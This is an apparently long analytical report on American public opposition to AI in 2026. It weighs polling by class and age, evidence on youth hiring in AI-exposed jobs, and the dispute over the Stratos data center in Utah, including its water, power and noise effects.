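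General opinion of AI differs even less between classes. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March 2026 and found that 44% of white college graduates and 43% of white people without a degree were pessimistic about AI's future, compared with 33% of Black respondents. Yet Groundwork found that Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to expect AI to replace their job. Groups that expect to lose more from AI are therefore not always more pessimistic about it.

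Low earners are more pessimistic than the richest about what AI will do to their own lives, but in Quinnipiac's poll opinion did not vary with income between $50,000 and $200,000. Opposition to AI is too evenly spread for either the laptop class or low earners to be its main source.

#### Do income differences survive controls?

People with high incomes are also more likely to have degrees, use AI and trust institutions. To learn whether income matters by itself, researchers have to compare people who are alike in these other respects.

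For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, Britain, China and India, how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The survey ran in December 2025. Their analysis controlled for education, occupation, perceived risk, knowledge of AI, political ideology, and trust in government and technology firms. Support for regulation increased with income and education, but occupation made no significant difference. If expected job loss were the main reason people want rules, support should have varied between occupations.

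But people can want AI regulated without opposing it. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of possible policies. A group with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than other people did, but had a stronger preference for government oversight over self-regulation by companies. Prosperous people seem to want the state to regulate AI, but somewhat less cautiously.

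Controlling for perceived risk may also hide part of the effect of income. If low income makes people want regulation by making them see AI as dangerous, then comparing only people who see the same danger leaves out that effect. Lundgren and Tallberg also controlled for knowledge of AI but not for how much people use it, so we can't tell from their results whether rich people are more favorable because they are rich or because they use AI more.

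The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People may like AI because they use it at work, or use it because they already liked it. A worker may oppose AI because she expects to lose her job, but that expectation may itself come from distrust of AI companies. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that a significant part of the public believes AI harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them. People who believed this were more inclined to support policies that delay job losses than policies that help workers adapt. The economic explanation of the backlash predicts this connection, but the beliefs also followed party lines, so political loyalty may have shaped both the beliefs and the policy preferences.

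### Would compensation soften the opposition?

If workers oppose AI because they expect to lose income, replacing that income should make them less hostile. Jacobs tested part of this idea by asking workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. The offers rose from 60% to 120% of current salary in steps of 10 percentage points, with benefits such as health insurance and pensions unchanged.

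In Jacobs's model, the required income depends on what else people get from working, such as purpose, company or status:

required income = salary + (non-monetary value of the job − non-monetary value of life without it) ÷ value of an extra dollar

For example, a teacher who earns $50,000 a year and would need another $8,000 to make up for losing her classroom would ask for $58,000. A colleague with the same salary who would give up $15,000 a year for more free time would accept $35,000.

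Most workers resembled the second teacher. A slight majority would leave for 80% of their salary, and about three-quarters would leave for 100%, but 20% refused even 120%. Low earners and high earners refused about equally often, at 21% and 22%, so attachment to work is not limited to the professional class. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind supported the survey.

The result suggests that money could make up for much of what workers would lose. However, the survey's offer was far more generous than ordinary unemployment benefits, and choosing to leave a job is different from learning that a machine has replaced you. Some workers also want help to keep working. In a poll reported by The New Republic, working-class Americans favored a large retraining program, funded partly by a tax on corporations that replace workers with AI. Working Families Power, a group allied with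 the left-leaning Working Families Party, commissioned the poll.

Jacobs found the least fear of replacement in Denmark, where employers can easily dismiss workers, but people get generous support while they look for new work. The economic version would predict this, although Denmark differs from the other three countries in many ways. People who worked mainly for pay were the most worried about AI's effects on society, which also fits the economic version. But among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, political pessimism rose most steeply in those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status. A guaranteed income would replace their pay but would not compensate them for losing these other benefits.

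## Young people and the market for first jobs

In May 2026, students at several American universities booed graduation speakers who praised AI. Most of the students were about to look for their first job, so AI could leave them worse off before they had earned anything from their degrees.

### The graduation ceremonies

On May 8 the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield told arts, humanities and communication graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution". They booed, and she turned around in surprise to ask the people behind her what had happened. Some students yelled "AI SUCKS!", according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'*. The audience cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in their lives a few years earlier.

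Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes what happened at other ceremonies. On May 9 the record executive Scott Borchetta told graduates of Middle Tennessee State University that AI was "rewriting production as we sit here", and answered their boos with "Deal with it". On May 15 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was booed repeatedly at the University of Arizona. Students at Glendale Community College near Phoenix complained that an AI system reading out their names as they crossed the stage got some wrong and skipped others.

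The students gave various reasons. Sami Wargo, who had studied digital media at Marquette University in Milwaukee, joined in booing an AI evangelist from the software company Adobe. She had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026, *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*). Many of the advertisements asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it. A future pediatrician told NPR that she worried about the planet and harm to minority communities as well as jobs. Some of the shouting in Arizona was about Schmidt's name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which is not evidence of wrongdoing. In June hundreds of Stanford students walked out on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, only partly because of AI (Bove, 2026, *Hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their grad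 ceremony*).

At Harvard, the comedian Ronny Chieng drew loud applause by telling students that their mission was to "destroy AI" (General, 2026, *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard*). Technology firms recruit heavily at Harvard, so if expected job loss were the only motive for hostility to AI, its graduates should have been less hostile than others. The audience may also just have enjoyed the joke.

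News reports can't show how common the booing was, because a speech about AI that isn't booed doesn't make the news. Surveys are a better guide to what young people think.

### Opinion by age

Pew Research Center has published its question about concern and excitement by age. These are the shares who felt more concerned than excited:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
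| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023. Since then it has risen another 13 points among people under 30, changed little among those aged 30 to 49 or over 65, and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The national total has stayed level even though some age groups moved in opposite directions. If about a fifth of the 2026 respondents were under 30, the margin of error for that group was at least 4 points, too small to explain a 13-point rise.

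Concern rose and then fell, as the panic theory predicts, only among people aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group until 2025, but now only the oldest group is more concerned than they are.

Young people also became more pessimistic about work. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. It rose by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49 and by 3 to 5 points among older people.

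Gallup found an even sharper change among 18- to 29-year-olds. The share who said AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 62% to 75%, and the share expecting it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The share with no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

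### Young people who fear for themselves

The people who grew up with AI have become some of its harshest critics, and they fear mainly for their own future. In technology panics such as those over radio dramas and comic books, it is usually older people who fear for the young, while the young mostly want to keep listening and reading.

About half of Americans aged 14 to 29 use AI daily or weekly, according to a Gallup poll that Hollingsworth and Gecker cite, which also found that this age group had grown angrier about AI over the past year. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected AI to reduce job opportunities, a larger share than in any older generation.

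This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear AI because they didn't grow up with it, since many of the 2026 graduates were starting college when ChatGPT appeared. But it doesn't refute the panic theory, because none of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria concerns age, and young people can exaggerate a danger too.

Some of the students who booed AI probably used it themselves. *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes in its headline that hatred of AI hasn't stopped students from cheating with it. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a student who refuses to use a chatbot may get worse grades if most of her classmates write their essays with one. She can reasonably use it and still wish that nobody had it. Using AI for homework is also compatible with objecting when an employer uses it instead of hiring a junior copywriter.

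### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests whether young Americans are already losing work in occupations exposed to AI. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and tracks employment by age in each group.

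Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones. That loss therefore doesn't mean that AI took the jobs of a fifth of young workers. Employment at all ages grew by 6%, and experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as those in other occupations.

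Firms made the reduction mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, even in the most exposed occupations. A new graduate could therefore send out 30 applications and get no offers, even though people who already had jobs might have noticed no change.

The best clue that AI played a part is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, but not in those where they mostly work on tasks with it. This distinction comes from Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mainly textbook knowledge.

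### Interest rates, remote work and weak hiring

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed and proposed interest rates as an alternative. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched, and more expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Remote work is another possible explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people.

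Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in firms with records going back to 2018. The table gives the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, before and after adjusting for other differences between the occupations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

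| Adjusted for | Difference in percentage points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

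Remote work explains a little of the gap in the payroll data. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it explained much more in online career profiles and job advertisements, and it is still unclear why the results differ.

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the gap and leaving open the possibility that there is none. Graduates may have had trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, such as what they failed to learn during the pandemic. But AI may also hurt graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

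A general slowdown in hiring could also look like an effect of AI. Both hiring and job losses have fallen since 2022, which is worse for people looking for a first job than for people who already have one. Occupations exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would quickly leave them with fewer 22- to 25-year-olds. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, for whom this effect should be weaker.

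The gap may not be the same size in the country as a whole. The payroll sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it could easily have been due to chance. Results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of the difference.

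AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, but nobody knows by how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Other researchers have found similar declines in hiring among young workers in AI-exposed occupations in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute.

### Why France and Canada give different answers

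*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the French central bank in October 2026, reports a similar finding. Since late 2022, according to the paper, employers have reduced permanent hiring of young people more in occupations that AI can perform or assist with than in others. The paper also reports that fewer contracts ended, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

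The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), from the French news site Journal du Net. The decline among people aged 21 to 29 amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs fell 28% and that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. Because of that overlap, it is as difficult in France as in the United States to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

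Statistics Canada was more skeptical, finding little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

The Canadian conclusion contradicts the others less than it seems to, because it answers a different question. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 10% in jobs that AI can't do and by 14% in jobs that it can. A researcher who asks why hiring fell will correctly attribute most of the fall to something other than AI, since hiring also fell by 10% in jobs that AI can't do. Another who asks whether hiring fell further in jobs that AI can do will also be right to report a gap of 4 percentage points.

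The studies also used different measures, with the American one focusing on the number of young people employed and the French one on new permanent contracts. Hiring reacts faster than employment, because most people who already have jobs keep them. An employer who hires 28% fewer juniors may still have almost as many staff a year later. Canada may also have had a different economy, or firms that adopted AI more slowly.

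Hollingsworth and Gecker report that unemployment among American college graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years. The cause matters less to a graduate looking for work than to an economist. Young people are right that first jobs have become harder to find, but they may be blaming AI for more of the problem than it has caused.

### Executives' forecasts

Some of the most frightening predictions come from the people who build AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate concern about entry-level work with a 2025 warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The New Republic's *For White-Collar Workers, AI Also Stands for "Apocalyptic Insecurity"* quotes one forecast of similar losses within five years and another that white-collar jobs will disappear within months. The sociologist Victor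 Chen told the magazine that workers no longer have an obvious response, such as getting a college degree.

Forecasts like these have probably influenced public opinion. In the payroll data, experienced workers in exposed occupations have not fallen behind. Yet the share of 45- to 59-year-olds who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 75% to 84% in a year. Their own job losses can't explain much of that increase, so they must be relying on news, forecasts, or what they have seen AI do. Worry also spread in Europe. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

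There are good reasons to doubt the executives. A company that sells AI benefits if employers believe it can do their staff's work. Employers also have a motive to exaggerate, and DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

Firms that use AI give much milder forecasts. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. In a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. But firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

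The payroll data allow a rough check on the five-year forecast. Employment of young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen by about 3% a year since late 2022. To halve in five years, it would have to fall by about 13% a year, roughly four times as fast. The forecast therefore implies a sharp acceleration. That could happen, because AI can improve very quickly. Its score on one set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But employers would have to reorganize work around better models before those models replaced anyone.

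Most young people told pollsters they expected fewer jobs in ten or twenty years, a much weaker claim than Amodei's forecast. Even that could be wrong, since earlier waves of technology eventually led to more employment and higher real wages. But such gains may come too late to help someone choosing a degree now, as the prosperity of the 1850s did for most of the handloom weavers. A student has to commit several years to a field before anyone knows which forecast is right, so she can reasonably take a credible warning seriously without being convinced by it.

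Employers hear the same forecasts, and a manager who expects software to do junior work in two years may stop hiring trainees now. Graduates would then be right to worry about their first jobs, even if the software never becomes good enough to do that work.

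## Opposition to data centers

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store files, run websites, and train and operate AI models. Unlike a chatbot, a data center has a physical location, so people who object to it can complain at a council meeting.

The computers in a data center run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A 100-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes, and developers now plan AI sites of several thousand megawatts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Operators can cool the computers by evaporating water or with sealed pipes and fans, which use less water but more electricity. The fans and backup generators are noisy.

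In return, a locality gets tax revenue, a lot of construction work and few permanent jobs. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and its legislative auditors studied them in 2024. They found that building a typical data center takes about 1,500 workers at its peak, while running it takes about 50. Data centers supplied from under 1% to 31% of local government revenue, depending on the county.

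### The Stratos project in Utah

In January 2026 Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, was in talks with Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the show *Shark Tank*. O'Leary wanted to build a data center called Stratos on a 40,000-acre site near the Great Salt Lake in Box Elder County, a rural and heavily Republican area. Its own gas-fired power plants would supply up to 9 gigawatts, more than double what the state uses, according to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*.

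Lee Perry, one of the three county commissioners, said in KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026) that they heard only rumors until about the end of March, when a landowner called to say he had a deal. On April 24 the board of the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that can grant tax breaks and control land use, approved the project area. The commissioners met on May 4 in front of hundreds of people at the county fairgrounds and took no public comments. When the crowd shouted at them, they left the room and approved the project 3–0 by remote link.

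Perry defended the agreement by saying the county could not have stopped the project. The land had no zoning, so a developer could have submitted building plans, and the county would have had 21 days to find a safety problem or approve them. Perry said that by agreeing, the commissioners at least got money for fire trucks and other services. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* promised the county $30 million a year at first, up to $108 million later, and 2,000 permanent jobs.

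Many opponents were angrier about the terms and the haste than about AI. Brenna Williams, a retired econometrician and a Republican, objected that the developers would pay an energy tax of 0.5% instead of 6%, a few years after the county raised property taxes on its many retirees. She started a campaign for a referendum, which the county rejected. Thousands of people paid $15 each to file protests over water rights, and the applicant withdrew its first request on May 6. O'Leary claimed on Fox News that local activists were paid agents of the Chinese Communist Party. By early June he had agreed to cut the project by half, though he didn't make clear whether he meant the land or the computers.

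In the Republican primaries that month, Perry and his fellow commissioner Boyd Bingham lost their seats. So did Stuart Adams, the state senate president and chair of MIDA's board. In FOX 13's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties*, Perry blamed the data center vote. KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* quoted political experts who attributed Adams's defeat partly to voters' years of annoyance with legislative leaders. Some of the campaigning was less local than it looked. KSL's *Democratic firm behind 'Republican' campaign seeks to oust commissioners over data center* reported that a Democratic firm spent nearly $11,000 on advertising in the name of "Republicans Against the Stratos Project Data Center".

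The developers kept working, saying "Elections change personnel, they don't change the work in front of us" (KSL, *Data center developers move forward despite voter backlash*). By October three lawsuits were pending and the company had limited the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts (KSL, *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*). It then filed a new water request, which drew more than 900 formal protests (Winslow, 2026, *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?*). In the first week of December the commissioners, including Perry, zoned the county's unzoned land and banned data centers of 10 megawatts or more from unincorporated areas. The ban does not apply to Stratos, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

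### How fast opinion turned

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in a survey conducted March 2–18, 2026. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

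In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain in their own words why they supported or opposed data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about costs, such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself accounted for most of the rest. Among supporters, 55% named jobs as a reason.

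Three pollsters have asked about local data centers more than once:

| Pollster | Earlier opposition | Later opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research (voters) | 26% in March 2025, 52% in December 2025 | 65% in April 2026 |
| Navigator Research | 32% in December 2025 | 58% in September 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (adult citizens) | 49% in the survey ending in March 2026 | 61% in June–July 2026 |

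The first row comes from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, the second from Boudreau (2026), *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, and the third from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Two of the pollsters' results for December 2025 differed by 20 points, perhaps because one made it easier to answer "not sure". The level of opposition is therefore uncertain, but all three pollsters found a steep rise. An August 2026 poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, a data service, found 75% opposed. TechRadar reports that strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

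Opposition to local data centers is bipartisan. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed having one in their area. The gap between the parties was slightly larger in Gallup's poll, where 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. Republicans who oppose data centers disagree with their own president, who in August accused communities that block them of choosing poverty.

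In September a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year and that Republicans and Democrats were unusually close on the issue (PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026)). In 2025, 41% of Americans were already at least very concerned about these effects, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*.

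### Electricity bills

Higher energy costs were the most common worry in Navigator's September poll, chosen by 44%. Whether a data center raises its neighbors' bills depends largely on how much the power company has to build for it. Suppose a company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 10 cents. A data center then buys another 2 billion. If serving it takes $100 million a year in new plants and lines, everyone's share falls:

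$1.1 billion ÷ 12 billion = 9.2 cents

If it takes $400 million, everyone's share rises:

$1.4 billion ÷ 12 billion = 11.7 cents

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that growth in a state's electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to lower its average electricity prices. Many power companies had spare capacity in those years, and new customers helped pay for it.

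Capacity has since become scarce in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from Illinois to New Jersey. Its operator holds auctions in which power plants bid for payments to be available when demand is high. PJM's independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers had added $23.1 billion to the cost of three yearly auctions, which is presumably the $23 billion estimate in Fortune (2026). That averages about $115 per person per year, although businesses pay part of it. Customers also pay to connect data centers to the grid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states solely to connect private data centers (NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026)).

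Virginia's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share at the time, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040. The complaint about bills is thus well supported for PJM but much weaker for the country as a whole. It hardly applies to Stratos, which would generate its own power, unless its demand for gas raises prices for everyone else.

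The belief that data centers raise electricity bills has spread faster than the evidence for it has grown. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who held this belief in Politico's polls rose from 43% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in July. Mike Greenfield, whose firm ran the Heatmap poll, told Pluribus News that people were making this connection "rightly or wrongly".

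### Water

Nationally, data centers use little water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly what American public water systems supply in half a day. The power plants that serve them used about twelve times as much. Ben Abbott, an ecologist at Brigham Young University, told New Lines Magazine that Utah's 35 existing data centers use a fraction of a percent of the state's water. He called fears about data centers and water largely overblown, even though he is a leading opponent of Stratos. A single large site can still use a large share of a small town's water. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

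Estimates of Stratos's water use differed enormously. A report that circulated in the spring said it could use up to 50,000 acre-feet, or 16 billion gallons, a year. The governor's office said that there would be "no continuous water draw" and that daily use would resemble that of a large office complex. In October the developer asked to consume 987 acre-feet a year, about a fiftieth of the spring estimate. That is still about 880,000 gallons a day, far more than a large office complex would typically use.

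The method of cooling the power plants can account for most of this gap. A review by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that efficient gas plants consume about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour if they evaporate water in cooling towers, and about 2 gallons if they use air. Running 9 gigawatts all year produces about 79 million megawatt-hours:

79 million × 200 gallons ≈ 16 billion gallons

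79 million × 2 gallons ≈ 0.16 billion gallons

The first result matches the opponents' estimate. The developer's figure of 0.32 billion gallons covers a slightly smaller power plant plus the data center. That figure looks possible with air cooling but not with cooling towers.

Abbott said in KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* that no comparable gas plant gets so much power from so little water. That seems too strong, since air-cooled plants exist. But he also complained that the developer had not explained how it would achieve this, and he has a point, because the application describes the power plant as gas turbines in one place and as piston engines in another.

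The water now irrigates a ranch, and the two sides also disagree about what would happen to it without the data center. KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application* reports that five environmental groups argue the source is connected to the Great Salt Lake, which has lost most of its water. O'Leary's company answers that it would consume less than the ranch does, pipe the remainder closer to the lake and publish its meter readings every year. Regulators could make that limit a binding condition, which would protect the lake better than relying on either side's forecast.

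### Noise, heat and air

Noise is a real but very local problem. Virginia's auditors found that the constant hum of some data centers bothers people who live close by, though it is usually too quiet to damage hearing or break local noise rules. A third of the state's data centers were near homes. Building farther from homes and using better fans can solve most of the problem, and Stratos would have few neighbors.

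A physicist at Utah State University calculated that the Stratos data center would release 23 nuclear bombs' worth of heat into the valley every day. That is about right for bombs of the size dropped on Hiroshima, if the waste heat from the power plants is included. But the comparison exaggerates the danger, because sunlight delivers about twice as much heat to the same 40,000 acres on an average day. The extra heat could still harm nearby ranches, because it would continue at night, when their grass depends on condensation.

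Air pollution gets less attention in the polls than it deserves, at least for sites that burn gas. Generating 7.5 gigawatts around the clock with gas would emit roughly 24 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, while all of Utah's energy use emits about 60 million. The company says it will add other sources of power over time. Opponents may have concentrated on water partly because Utah lets anyone protest a water request for a $15 fee, and the developer had not yet applied for an air permit.

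### Does the opposition look like a panic?

Opposition to data centers that doubles within a year looks volatile, and majorities in both parties are something like the consensus that Goode and Ben-Yehuda require for a moral panic. Many people also have firm opinions about data centers but know little about them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few Americans claim to know a lot about them, and Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that many were still unsure about them or unfamiliar with them in September.

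Opinion may have changed so quickly largely because voters knew little about data centers. The 51% who supported a local data center in March 2025 had probably never thought about one, so they had no strong opinion. Developers then proposed far larger sites, and people learned about their effects.

The alarm started with the public, whereas Cohen's account would suggest that it started with the press or politicians. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg, who calls it a "bottom up, organic movement". In Box Elder County, residents were already campaigning against the project while the governor, the legislature's leaders and the commissioners all supported it. O'Leary and the technology companies are also much more powerful than the folk devils of most panics.

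Opposition to data centers reflects more than fear of AI. Annenberg found that opinion of AI held steady over the four months in which opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. In a July Fox News poll, dislike of AI ranked far behind energy and water as a reason to oppose data centers. The two attitudes may be linked over a longer period, since AI's favorable ratings fell in Navigator's polls between December and September.

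Some of the claims against data centers are disproportionate. Opponents name water as often as energy in Gallup's survey, although the evidence for a national water problem is much weaker than the evidence on electricity costs in PJM. But supporters exaggerated too, and the public had no independent study of Stratos. People who hear 50,000 acre-feet from one side and "no continuous water draw" from the other can reasonably ask for a delay until there are reliable figures.

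### Or ordinary resistance to nearby building?

America Is All In (2026), a coalition that supports climate action, found that Americans supported building data centers in the country by 43% to 34% but opposed them in their own community by 44% to 35%. People often resist prisons, landfills and apartment blocks near their homes in the same way, while accepting that they have to be built somewhere.

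Other polls suggest that ordinary resistance to nearby building explains only part of the opposition. In an April poll by Change Research, between 51% and 55% of voters opposed data centers in the country as a whole, depending on whether the question mentioned AI. Local opposition was 65%, which is 10 to 14 points higher. By October most Americans opposed building more data centers at all, according to the poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. Ordinary resistance to building also can't explain why people would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center, unless they think the plant would benefit them more.

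Fortune reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data center. That would be evidence of panic if people living near one were less worried, but we can't infer this from the figure, because most supporters presumably don't live near one either. People also have the most reason to object before construction starts, when they can still change the outcome.

### Who bears the costs and who gains

Boudreau points out that much of the construction is happening in rural areas, the Midwest and the South. Gallup found the most opposition in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%) and the least in the West (63%). This pattern is consistent with people reacting to actual projects, although the regional differences are modest.

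The financial gains from AI go largely to high earners. Lichtenberg cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the top 20% of American earners hold 87% of shares and mutual funds, so they profit most when AI companies grow. In Politico's July poll, only 16% thought data centers benefited both their local area and the country. Lichtenberg concludes that the public has understood "the class system at work in the economy".

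If expected economic loss were behind the opposition, though, people with less money should oppose data centers more. Gallup found no meaningful difference by income or education. Its survey was large enough to find an income difference on nuclear plants, where Gallup (2026) reports 45% opposition in households earning $100,000 or more and between 56% and 60% in the others. Navigator's September poll found 60% opposition to local data centers among people earning under $50,000, barely above the 58% for everyone.

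Resentment of elites better explains the opposition in Box Elder County. Williams complained that "podunk retired people" would be supporting billionaires. Activists discovered that the speaker of the state house had recently bought thousands of acres near the site. A political consultant quoted by Axios called Adams a "proxy" for anger about the data center and perceived elitism among Republican leaders. But one of the project's angriest critics was Karen Marriott, an heir to the hotel fortune, whose family foundation had just given $10 million to help save the lake.

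Landownership divided the county's ranchers more clearly than income did. One of them planned to sell his 16,000 acres to the project. Odell Rinderknecht, who runs cattle a few miles away, feared that the project's wells would dry up his spring. Tim Douglas, who farms in the next valley, worried more about neighbors telling him what he could do with his land, and said he would prefer a data center there to another house on good farmland. Each judged the project partly by its effect on his own property, a form of self-interest that has little to do with class.

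### Moratoria, blocked projects and elections

Local resistance has become expensive for developers. Citizens blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to a count by the tracking group Data Center Watch that Lichtenberg reports. The count includes delayed projects, and Stratos shows how much these can still advance. A developer blocked in one county may also build in another.

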